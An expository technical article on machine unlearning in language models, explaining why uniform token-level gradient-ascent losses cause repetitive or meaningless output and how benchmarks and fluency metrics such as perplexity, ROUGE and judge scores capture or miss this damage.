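# How uniform token-level unlearning losses damage fluency in language models

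## Unlearning and the loss on each token

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as though it had never been trained on some of its data. For large language models, developers usually collect examples of text the model should stop producing, then fine-tune it with a short further round of training that makes those examples less likely. The simplest such method lowers the probability of every word in an unwanted answer, including common words like "the" and "is" as well as the name or date. Afterwards, the model may answer in repeated or meaningless words.

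Most of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy and copyright law. Language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the laws that create a need for unlearning. Regulators and publishers have already taken legal action over what models learn from their training data. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, although a court later overturned the decision, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*).

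The clean way to unlearn data is to delete it and train the model again from scratch. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, consider unlearning successful if the model behaves like one trained only on the remaining data, but they note that retraining is often intractable. Removal requests also arrive one at a time, and each would need its own retraining run. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, estimate that retraining a model with 2.7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 million times as much computation as unlearning.

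All this work uses two sets of examples: a forget set, whose content the model should stop producing, and a retain set, on which its behaviour should stay the same.

### From next-token probabilities to a loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of four tokens, "quick", "fast", "er" and "est", that can form six words, including "quicker" and "fastest". At each position in a text, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

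Take a question that asks for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, with the answer "The author's name is Hina Ameen." Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) discuss this pair in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. It comes from a benchmark of questions about invented authors, which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *TOFU*. Write $x$ for the question and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

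$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Ordinary training minimises the negative of this sum, the cross-entropy loss. The loss is zero when the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and it grows as any of those probabilities falls. At each position, the model is given the true earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. So the term for "Ameen" measures how well the model predicts the surname when "Hina" is in the context.

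### Reversing the sign

Gradient ascent (GA) runs this training backwards on the forget set. It raises the cross-entropy loss, which is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} 1 \cdot \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

averaged over the examples in the forget set. The weight of 1 is normally invisible, but it is the subject here: the term for "is" counts exactly as much as the term for "Hina". Maini and colleagues divide the sum by the length of the answer, which changes the weight to $1/T$ and still treats all tokens within an answer alike. A forget loss of this kind, with one weight for every answer token, is a uniform loss.

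Jang and colleagues brought the method to language models by simply negating the training objective. Earlier work on unlearning in neural networks had mostly dealt with making image classifiers forget a whole class, such as cats, out of a few tens of classes. A language model has to forget a sequence of tokens, each chosen from roughly 50,000. Jang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, using 200-token passages from its training data, usually 32 at a time.

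They stopped unlearning once the target passages were no easier to predict or extract than text the model had never seen. This stopping rule already contains the idea of a reference model. On unseen text, the models' top guess matched the true next token about 30 to 34% of the time, so unlearning never aimed for zero accuracy.

Unlearning to this threshold damaged dialogue more in the smaller models. The average score on four dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6 for the model with 125 million parameters, from 11.5 to 8.5 for the 1.3-billion model, and from 11.5 to 11.1 for the 2.7-billion model. The 1.3-billion model's dialogue got clearly worse even though its average accuracy on nine classification benchmarks hardly moved (49.8% before, 49.7% after), so a model can lose some of its ability to write while still choosing the right option from a list.

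### Which tokens carry the information

In the answer "The author's name is Hina Ameen.", only the last two words identify anyone. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) use the term "forget-specific" for tokens that carry the information to be removed, such as names, dates and quantities. The remaining tokens are structural. They serve grammar, punctuation or stock phrasing, or repeat the question, and a model would predict them without having seen the forget set. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction between "unwanted words" and "general words", and notes that the general words also appear in the retain set. For example, "The author's" and "name is" appear again in the same benchmark's answer to a question about an author born in Taipei, "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa."

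The table shows three models for the running example, with invented probabilities. Each word counts as one token, though a real tokeniser would probably split the name into more pieces.

| Token | Kind | Original model | Retrained model | Same GA loss, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | structural | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| author | structural | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 's | structural | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
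| name | structural | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| is | structural | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Hina | forget-specific | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Ameen | forget-specific | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| . | structural | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| **log p(y\|x)** | | **−0.1** | **−12.5** | **−12.5** |

The retrained model lacks information about the author, but it can still begin a sentence about an author's name. More than nine tenths of its drop in log-probability comes from the two name tokens. In the last column, every token has lost the same amount of log-probability, which badly damages the grammar and still leaves "Hina" about 200 times *more* likely than it should be. The GA loss is the same for both models because it depends only on the sum over tokens. Which outcome a training run comes closer to therefore depends on how the updates act on the model's parameters.

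The proportions in this example are typical. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, marked the sensitive spans in the forget answers of TOFU and found that they make up between 25.5% and 28.2% of the tokens, depending on the size of the forget set. Nearly three quarters of the terms in the GA loss therefore apply to tokens that nobody asked to remove. Some forget answers contain no sensitive span, such as a statement that there is no publicly available information on whether an author is working on new books, but GA suppresses them too.

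Even after correct forgetting, a model can still predict most of the tokens in the forget answers. Zhai and colleagues also measured this, using retrained models that had never seen those answers. Given the true preceding tokens, the retrained Llama-2-7B ranked the correct next token first in 66.7% of cases, compared with 99.9% for the original model. The retrained Llama-3.1-8B did so in 61.7% of cases.

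The two kinds of token are less distinct than they appear in the table. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports that a Llama model with one billion parameters gave informative tokens, the paper's term for forget-specific ones, a probability of about 0.95 before unlearning, and that the retrained models still gave them about 0.4. Presumably many of these tokens are easy to guess from context, such as the second half of a name after the first half, or a common literary genre. The distinction also suits privacy better than copyright. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note that privacy protects a fact in any wording, whereas copyright protects only the wording. When the request concerns a verbatim passage, the model should stop reproducing its exact sequence of words, including the function words.

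### Adding a retain loss

The obvious way to limit the damage is to keep training on what should stay. Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\text{forget set}) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\text{retain set})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ is the weight on the retain loss. Maini and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ and draw one random retain example for every forget example, so the compute needed for unlearning grows only with the size of the forget set.

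The retain loss is computed on other answers, so it doesn't change the weights in the GA sum. It raises the probability of "The author's" in the answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, while the forget loss lowers it in a very similar context. Yüce and colleagues make the choice of which tokens to unlearn explicit by putting a weight $z_i$ between 0 and 1 in front of each term of the forget loss. GA and GradDiff both correspond to $z_i = 1$ for every token. An ideal selective loss would set $z_i$ to 1 for "Hina" and "Ameen" and to 0 for the other six tokens.

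### The benchmarks

TOFU, the source of the running example, has become the standard test bed. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each, and fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20). Because the authors do not exist, a model could only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. The retrained model therefore takes little compute to produce, since it only requires fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on the retain set.

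Two scores summarise a result. TOFU forget quality starts from the truth ratio, which compares how likely a model finds wrong answers and a right one:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } p(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over five wrong answers } \hat a}{p(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The right answer $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the original, and the exponents correct for length. If the original answer says that an author writes historical fiction, a wrong answer keeps the sentence and changes the genre to romance. Computing the ratio for every forget question gives one distribution for the unlearned model and one for the retrained model, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether the two differ. Forget quality is the p-value of this test. A high value means that the test cannot tell the models apart, and a value below 0.05 conventionally means that it can. (Yüce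 and colleagues use the name "forget quality" for something else, a percentage drop in a score from a language-model judge.)

Model utility measures performance outside the forget set. It combines three measures (probability of the right answer, word overlap with it, and truth ratio) on three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and world facts. The nine scores are combined with a harmonic mean, so a single very low score sharply lowers the result. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have a harmonic mean of 0.08 but an ordinary average of 0.80.

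Neither score measures what the model writes in answer to a forget question. Forget quality uses the likelihood of fixed sentences, and model utility excludes the forget set. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading this can be. After gradient ascent on the 1% split, the base-10 logarithm of the p-value had risen from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still recited forget answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and mother a game developer. A p-value near one in 100,000 still clearly fails the test, so the example is stronger evidence against ranking methods by how much the score has risen than against the test itself.

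Two other benchmarks use targets other than fictitious authors. *RWKU* (2024) targets 200 real famous people, with 13,131 probes for knowledge the model should forget and 11,379 for neighbouring knowledge it should keep. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) introduces KnowUnDo, which sorts questions about copyrighted works and synthetic private details by whether the law would require a model to forget the information or allow it to keep it.

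### Over-forgetting

A retrained model gives a baseline for defining over-forgetting, which is suppression beyond what that model would show, or the loss of abilities that nobody targeted.

*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* measures the suppression directly. On the 5% split, the retrained model gives informative tokens a probability of 0.384 and the GA model gives them 0.309. On the 1% split, the figures are 0.399 and 0.339. In both cases, GA makes the tokens less likely than they would be if the model had never trained on the forget data. On the 10% split, GA leaves them too likely, at 0.578 compared with 0.415 for the retrained model.

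An unlearning method should preserve untargeted abilities almost completely, because retraining without the forget data does. In tests by Zhai and colleagues on the 5% split, Llama-2-7B had a model utility of 0.628 before unlearning and 0.627 after retraining. GradDiff reduced it to 0.358. Plain gradient ascent reduced it less, to 0.558, but also removed too little of the targeted knowledge. The model's top prediction still matched 92% of the tokens in the forget answers, compared with 67% for the retrained model.

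## What the damage looks like and how it is measured

A drop in model utility doesn't show whether a model can still write readable sentences. Its writing can break down in answers to forget-set questions, answers to retain-set questions, or general text such as replies to everyday instructions. A method can ruin one of these and leave another almost untouched, so how bad the damage appears depends heavily on which prompts the evaluators used.

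In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn four real-world topics in turn, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. After GradDiff, 84.1% of the model's answers to questions about these topics were gibberish, up from 0.4%. The model seemed nearly intact elsewhere, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.0% to 57.2%. When a language-model judge compared its replies to ordinary instructions with the original model's, it scored 47.4, where 50 would mean equal quality.

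The same experiment included negative preference optimization (NPO), a forget loss whose gradient shrinks as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. NPO produced much less gibberish than GradDiff on forget questions (25.3%) but did worse in the comparison of general replies (37.5). On another model, Ministral-3-3B, NPO again produced far less gibberish than GradDiff (12.8% against 94.1%), and this time its general replies were slightly better too.

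Accuracy on retain questions fell most near the forgotten topic. GradDiff lowered Llama's accuracy on retain questions by about 6 percentage points overall. On questions about the same subject but outside the forgotten topic, such as the year of the space shuttle Challenger's first flight, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 17.3%. These scores measure correctness, and a wrong answer can be fluent, but some answers were also incoherent. In a run where the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set, Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear twice in that word. The original model correctly answered "L". The GradDiff model answered "S" and then rambled about which letters matched.

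Gibberish in answers to forget questions counts as over-forgetting, because a retrained model would still write a readable sentence even though it wouldn't know the answer. The content of the gibberish is also uncontrolled, and some of the broken answers in this experiment contained invented, damaging claims about a real public figure.

### Fluency scores in the ReLearn experiments

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, scored readability on both forget and retain data. They unlearned Llama-2-7b-chat on the privacy part of KnowUnDo and on the 10% split of TOFU, and had GPT-4o rate the fluency and relevance of each answer from 1 to 5. Every figure is an average over three rounds of generating and rating answers. Some runs replaced the usual retain loss with a KL term, which penalises the model when its next-token probabilities on retain examples drift from the original model's. The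 paper's own method, ReLearn, trains the model on vague but readable replacement answers.

The table gives the KnowUnDo results. The forgetting rate is the share of forget answers that mention less than 30% of the key entities in the original answer, or that contradict it.

| Model | Fluency, forget | Fluency, retain | Perplexity, forget | Perplexity, retain | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
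| Original | 4.90 | 4.99 | 8.60 | 7.46 | 0.02 |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent + retain loss) | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.33 | 27.61 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent + KL term | 1.20 | 3.19 | 43.71 | 24.20 | 1.00 |
| NPO + retain loss | 1.12 | 3.76 | 1.46 | 6.33 | 0.99 |
| NPO + KL term | 4.65 | 4.75 | 27.08 | 19.32 | 0.82 |
| ReLearn | 4.94 | 4.99 | 13.23 | 7.18 | 0.88 |

GradDiff's answers to forget questions received almost the lowest possible fluency score, and its answers to retain questions scored little better. One test question was how fans could contact Priya Gupta, a fictitious author. The original model gave her email and home address. A variant of the GradDiff model repeated the word "at" until it reached the 128-token limit. This answer counts as a complete success under the forgetting rate because it contains none of the key entities.

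The retain answers were partly damaged in the same way. Asked about another author's award nominations, the GradDiff variant began "Besides the at at the Venice Lux at at the 2018". The corresponding NPO model wrote a mostly normal sentence with a single "at at" in the middle. The pattern was similar on TOFU, though GradDiff repeated a dollar sign and a question mark, and NPO repeated line breaks. GradDiff's fluency was 1.03 on forget questions and 2.05 on retain questions, while NPO's was 1.25 and 3.80.

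NPO with a KL term was an apparent exception, scoring 4.65 on forget questions. The KL term may not be the cause, though, because this run also forgot less and Xu and colleagues trained it with half the learning rate of the other NPO run. With a smaller model, gemma-2-2b-it, the same combination scored 2.03 on forget questions and 4.88 on retain questions. The KL term also did not reliably protect retain answers under gradient ascent. It raised their fluency to 3.19 on KnowUnDo, but on TOFU they scored 1.01, lower than with the ordinary retain loss.

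### Why perplexity misleads

The perplexity columns in the table don't follow the fluency columns. Perplexity is a traditional measure of how natural a text is to a language model:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)$$

Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Lower values usually indicate more fluent text. GradDiff's perplexity of 1.33 on forget questions corresponds to an average token probability of 0.75, while the original model's 8.60 corresponds to 0.12. GradDiff therefore scores far better than the original model, even though it writes "at at" and the original model writes sentences.

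Repetitive text can have low perplexity because repeated tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a string consists of "at" repeated 128 times, and a model gives the first "at" a probability of 0.01 and each of the others a probability of 0.95. The perplexity of the whole string is only 1.09, because the unlikely first token is just one of the 128 tokens in the average. In normal prose, several different tokens are plausible at many positions, so even a good sentence has a higher perplexity.

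Among the answers about Priya Gupta, the unreadable one had the lowest perplexity. The string of "at" scored 1.22, and the original model's fluent answer, which leaked her address, scored 7.43. ReLearn's answer was readable and private, suggesting that fans use established communication channels, but it scored 46.74.

Measurements of next-token probabilities after unlearning fit this explanation. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient-ascent-type methods concentrate the probability of the first answer token on a few candidates, often rare or irrelevant ones. *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows a gradient-ascent model that answered a TOFU question with "the the the" and put a probability of 0.93 on a single token. If every token in a text had that probability, the text's perplexity would be 1.08.

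Computing perplexity with a separate reference model, as *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) did to measure fluency, solves only part of the problem. The reference model doesn't share the damaged model's overconfidence, but after a dozen repetitions of "at", any competent language model will assign a high probability to another one, so repetitive text can still have low perplexity. The paper also reported a diversity score, which is useful alongside perplexity because repetition lowers it.

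Perplexity can also greatly overstate the damage. On TOFU retain questions, NPO with a retain loss had an average perplexity above 100 million, although GPT-4o rated its answers 3.80 for fluency. Guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000. Presumably a few answers contained tokens to which the scoring model assigned almost zero probability, and those answers dominated the average.

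### Scores for word overlap and repetition

ROUGE-L recall measures how much of a reference answer reappears in the model's answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, and divides its length by the length of the reference. N-gram entropy needs no reference. It measures how varied the short word sequences in a text are:

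$$H = -\sum_k f(k) \log_2 f(k)$$

*Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) defines fluency as a weighted average of the entropies for word pairs and triples in the text. Each entropy is calculated from $f(k)$, the share of all pairs (or triples) that are the pair (or triple) $k$.

The next table shows both scores for six-word answers to the question about the author born in Karachi. The reference answer is "The author's name is Hina Ameen", and the entropy is for word pairs only.

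| Answer | ROUGE-L recall | Pair entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The author's name is Hina Ameen | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| The author's name is Sara Malik | 0.67 | 2.32 |
| The author's name is is is | 0.67 | 1.92 |
| Malik is author's Sara The name | 0.33 | 2.32 |
| is is is is is is | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| I do not have that information | 0.00 | 2.32 |

ROUGE gives the same score to a readable answer with an invented name and to one that gets stuck repeating "is". It also scores a polite refusal lower than pure repetition. Researchers normally treat a lower ROUGE score on forget questions as better forgetting, so a collapsed model looks excellent. By this measure, GradDiff (0.02) looks better than ReLearn (0.30) on KnowUnDo.

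Sentences like these make ROUGE less reliable even as a test of forgetting, because most of the words it counts are structural. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well various metrics separate 30 models trained on the forget data from 30 trained without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, ROUGE scored 0.79 and a version of the truth ratio scored 0.95. They warn that ROUGE scores can reflect the template of TOFU's wordy answers rather than their content.

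N-gram entropy detects repetition well, but it doesn't measure whether the words form a coherent sentence. The fourth answer in the table is nonsense, but it gets the maximum score for its length because all five word pairs are different. Longer answers also tend to score higher because they can contain more distinct pairs.

The score that usually accompanies RWKU is of this type. Yüce and colleagues compute it on replies to AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. They call it repetitiveness, although a higher value means less repetition. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unlearned TOFU data with JensUn, a method built on a bounded distance between probability distributions, its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell only from 66.6% to 65.3%. But its repetitiveness score fell from 546 to 236, so its general text had become highly repetitive. A score computed only on general instructions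 can't detect gibberish that appears only in forget answers. In the experiment by Peleg and colleagues, GradDiff's score fell by 4%, from 752 to 722, although more than four fifths of its forget answers were gibberish.

### The Linguistic Score

Xu and colleagues tried to correct perplexity by combining it with two measures of vocabulary, which they took from research on the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease. Brunet's Index (BI) is lower when a text uses more varied words. For a text of $N$ words with $V$ different ones, it is

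$$\text{BI} = N^{V^{-0.165}}$$

Honoré's Statistic (HS) is higher when more of the vocabulary occurs only once. The Linguistic Score puts each of the three quantities on a scale from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, then takes their harmonic mean. With natural logarithms, the result simplifies to

$$\text{LS} = \frac{3}{3 + \text{PPL} + \text{BI} + 1/\text{HS}}$$

For 128 repetitions of "at", $V$ is 1 and Brunet's Index is 128, so the Linguistic Score is 3 / (3 + 1.22 + 128), or about 0.02. The original model's answer about Priya Gupta has an index of 8.34 and a score of 0.16. Repetition raises Brunet's Index and so lowers the Linguistic Score, even though it improves perplexity.

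The simplified formula also shows some weaknesses in the Linguistic Score. Honoré's Statistic is typically in the hundreds or thousands, so its reciprocal hardly affects the result. Perplexity still penalizes unusual but readable wording, and ReLearn's answer about Priya Gupta, which keeps her information private, scores only 0.05, a third of the leaking answer's score. On TOFU retain questions, the enormous average perplexity of NPO with a retain loss reduced its Linguistic Score to 0.00000001. GradDiff scored 0.03 there, although GPT-4o rated its answers much less fluent than NPO's.

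Nonsense made of varied words can also get a high Linguistic Score. When Xu and colleagues unlearned gemma-2-2b-it with gradient ascent and a KL term, the Linguistic Score on forget questions was 0.13, close to the original model's 0.16. GPT-4o rated the same answers 1.04 out of 5 for fluency. The reported perplexity of 12.34 implies a Brunet's Index of about 8, which is typical of ordinary prose, so the model probably produced a jumble of different words.

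Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. Perplexity and Brunet's Index can't fall below 1, so the formula can't give more than 0.6. Cong and colleagues adopted the ReLearn metrics but report values as high as 0.73, so they must have calculated theirs differently.

### Classifiers, judges and win rates

The remaining measures use a second model to assess the text. A gibberish classifier estimates whether a passage looks meaningless. Dorna and colleagues apply one to forget answers and call the result forget fluency, and Zhai and colleagues use the same approach. A classifier can catch jumbled words that n-gram entropy misses, but it will pass a well-written answer that is false or off topic because it measures only whether the text looks meaningful.

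A language-model judge can also score whether an answer is relevant to the question. The ReLearn experiments had GPT-4o score relevance separately from fluency, which covers clarity and grammar but not truth. In one example from its instructions, an answer that puts pepperoni, mushrooms and onions on a Margherita pizza gets 5 for fluency and 1 for relevance. On KnowUnDo, a model unlearned using NPO with a KL term scored 4.65 for fluency but only 3.49 for relevance on questions from the forget set.

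The GPT-4o ratings agree with human ratings at the bottom of the scale. Three volunteers who did not know which model wrote each answer gave variants of the GradDiff and NPO models 1.02 and 1.18 out of 5 for fluency. Cong and colleagues also asked three people to rate answers to 100 TOFU questions from 1 to 3. Gradient ascent scored 1.06 on forget questions and 1.40 on retain questions. Their GPT-4o-style fluency scores for gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU are identical to those in *ReLearn*, so only their human ratings look like independent confirmation. Neither check shows how well a judge can distinguish closer scores, such as 3.8 and 4.2.

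Win rate uses a judge to compare an unlearned model with the original on general instructions. In the version by Yüce and colleagues, the judge sees both replies without knowing which is which and rates each from 1 to 10. The win rate is

$$\text{WR} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \cdot \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

A value of 50 means the two models are equally good overall. The win rate can detect problems that n-gram entropy can't, such as varied but useless replies, and a win rate of 11 also confirmed the JensUn failure. However, it measures only general text and depends on the judge's preferences. A model could also reach 50 by improving some replies and worsening others.

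As in the experiments by Jang and colleagues, multiple-choice scores barely reflect the damage. The models that human readers rated 1.02 and 1.18 lost only about one percentage point on MMLU. On such tests, a damaged model can even appear to admit ignorance. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to questions about hazardous biology, and models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods chose it often. The models chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California" instead. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the options, the NPO model chose the two sentences 19.2% and 17.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random guessing.

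TOFU's model utility leaves out the forget set, so it can stay high even when every forget answer is unreadable. Dorna and colleagues therefore combine model utility with forget fluency when they rank methods. On this combined measure, NPO scores 0.99 and GradDiff scores 0.79, relative to 1.00 for the original model. The measure doesn't show how much of GradDiff's loss comes from unreadable forget answers and how much comes from damage elsewhere.

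## What gradient ascent does to the probabilities at one position

When a model answers a question with "the the the", the probabilities from which it picks each token have become distorted. A calculation for a single position shows how gradient ascent distorts them. The calculation treats the logits as numbers that training can change directly. In a real model, training changes the weights, and the same weights produce the logits at every position, so the calculation describes how the loss pushes the logits at one position, not the full effect of training.

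### One update to the logits

Write $z_k$ for the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ for its probability. The target $y$ is the token that appears at this position in the forget answer. The softmax function gives

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}, \qquad \log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_m e^{z_m}$$

Gradient ascent minimises $\log p_y$. The derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

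The 1 comes from the term $z_y$, which only the target has. The logarithm of the sum contributes $-p_k$ for every token, including the target. A training step moves each logit against its derivative, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\, p_j$$

The target's logit falls in proportion to $1 - p_y$, and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability. The total rise equals the fall, because the other tokens' probabilities sum to $1 - p_y$.

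Ordinary training makes the same update with the signs reversed. It raises the target's probability towards 1, so the push on the target's logit, $1 - p_y$ times the learning rate, shrinks as the model learns, and training stabilises. Gradient ascent lowers the probability towards 0, so the push grows as the model forgets. In the running example, the original model gives "Hina" a probability of 0.97, so the first push is 0.03 times the learning rate. Once the probability has fallen to 0.05, the push is 0.95 times the learning rate, more than 30 times as large.

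The retrained model in that example gives "Hina" a probability of 0.001, so correct forgetting would stop there. At that value, the push is still 0.999, close to its maximum. The update contains no information about what the retrained model would do, so training keeps lowering the probability past the correct value.

### Why the push never fades

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, explain excessive unlearning with a different quantity. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ is

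$$\nabla_\theta \log p_y = \frac{1}{p_y}\, \nabla_\theta\, p_y$$

The factor $1/p_y$ is called the inverse confidence. It grows as a token's probability falls, so training concentrates on tokens the model has already largely forgotten. At a probability of 0.001, the factor is 1,000, which suggests that the gradient explodes.

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the gradient on the logits as bounded but not vanishing. Its component for the target's logit approaches 1 as the target's probability approaches 0, and the norm of the full gradient at one position is at most $\sqrt{2}$.

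Both descriptions are correct. The factor $1/p_y$ multiplies the gradient of the probability itself, and that gradient shrinks as the probability falls. A small change in the target's logit changes its probability by $p_y(1-p_y)$ times as much, which is very little when $p_y$ is close to 0. The two effects cancel:

$$\frac{1}{p_y} \cdot p_y\,(1 - p_y) = 1 - p_y$$

| Probability of the target | Inverse confidence, 1/p | Slope of the probability, p(1 − p) | Push on the target's logit, 1 − p |
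|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.029 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.048 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The large factor therefore keeps the push on the logits from fading as the probability falls, but doesn't make it grow without bound. If training minimised the probability instead of its logarithm, the push would have the values in the third column of the table, peaking at a probability of 0.5 and almost disappearing by 0.001. Wang and colleagues use this fact in their remedy, weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's term by a power of its probability.

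The logarithm also means that the loss has no minimum, whereas ordinary cross-entropy can't fall below zero. The loss is −3.0 at a probability of 0.05, −6.9 at 0.001 and −92 at $10^{-40}$, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The derivative $1 - p_y$ would be zero only at a probability of 1, where the loss is at its highest.

In practice, the model almost never writes "Hina" whether its probability is 0.001 or $10^{-40}$. But the loss is far lower at $10^{-40}$, so training keeps changing the weights long after this has any practical effect on how often the model writes "Hina".

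### Growing logits and weights

To give a token a probability close to zero, a model needs logits that are far apart. Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the largest logit exceeds the target's by $G$. Then

$$-\log p_y \leq G + \log V$$

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11.8. A cross-entropy of 100 on one token therefore requires the largest logit to exceed that token's logit by at least 88 (about 100 − 11.8).

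Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stable Forgetting* that if gradient ascent drives the cross-entropy to infinity, the logits also grow without limit. The last layer computes the logits by multiplying its weights with the activations from the previous layer, so the weights, the activations or both must grow. If the activations stay bounded, the last layer's weights grow without limit. Otherwise, the gradient on those weights becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, because it is the product of the activations and a logit gradient that does not approach zero. Another theorem extends the instability result to earlier layers.

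These proofs cover multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers, under pure gradient ascent. Language models contain fully connected layers, but they also contain attention layers, which combine information from different positions. The theorems also describe what happens as training continues forever, so they don't predict whether a run of 60 steps will collapse.

Garg and colleagues found the same excessive weight growth in language models, even with a retain loss. They unlearned using GradDiff and LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. The growth was much stronger in the feedforward layers than in the attention layers. Because the retain loss is ordinary training, they concluded that the ascent on the forget set was the main cause.

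A retain loss can hold this growth back only if its gradient outweighs that of the forget loss, which stays close to full strength however small the probability becomes. Yin and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this, and their own results with GradDiff were mixed. On the 10% split of TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B kept a model utility of 0.470. Llama-3.1-8B ended with ROUGE scores of at most 0.09 on questions about real authors and world facts, none of which were in the forget set.

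### Collapse in experiments

Zhang and colleagues introduced the term "catastrophic collapse" for what happens when gradient ascent runs for too long. In 2024, they ran it on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes through the 5% forget split of TOFU. The split has 200 question-answer pairs and each update used 32, so the run took between 60 and 70 updates. Model utility quickly dropped to zero. The model's predictions moved rapidly away from the original model's, and its answers turned into gibberish.

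Forget quality also dropped after a brief rise, because a model that has unlearned too much differs from the retrained model too. On the 5% and 10% splits, gradient ascent never raised forget quality to the usual threshold of 0.05. On the 1% split, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell drastically, and adding a retain loss did not prevent the decline.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to how fast the parameters move. For logistic regression, a simple two-class model, they prove that the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO, whose updates shrink as unlearning proceeds. The proof assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the examples are nearly unrelated to one another.

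The proof assumes plain gradient steps, but the experiments on TOFU used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update according to the recent size of the gradients. Zhang and colleagues note that multiplying the whole loss by a constant does not change AdamW's step size. A growing push therefore does not directly produce larger steps. The relative size of the pushes still matters, because a token with probability 0.05 receives over 30 times the push of a token with probability 0.97 in the same batch. This supports Wang and colleagues' point that most of the push in gradient ascent goes to tokens the model has already forgotten.

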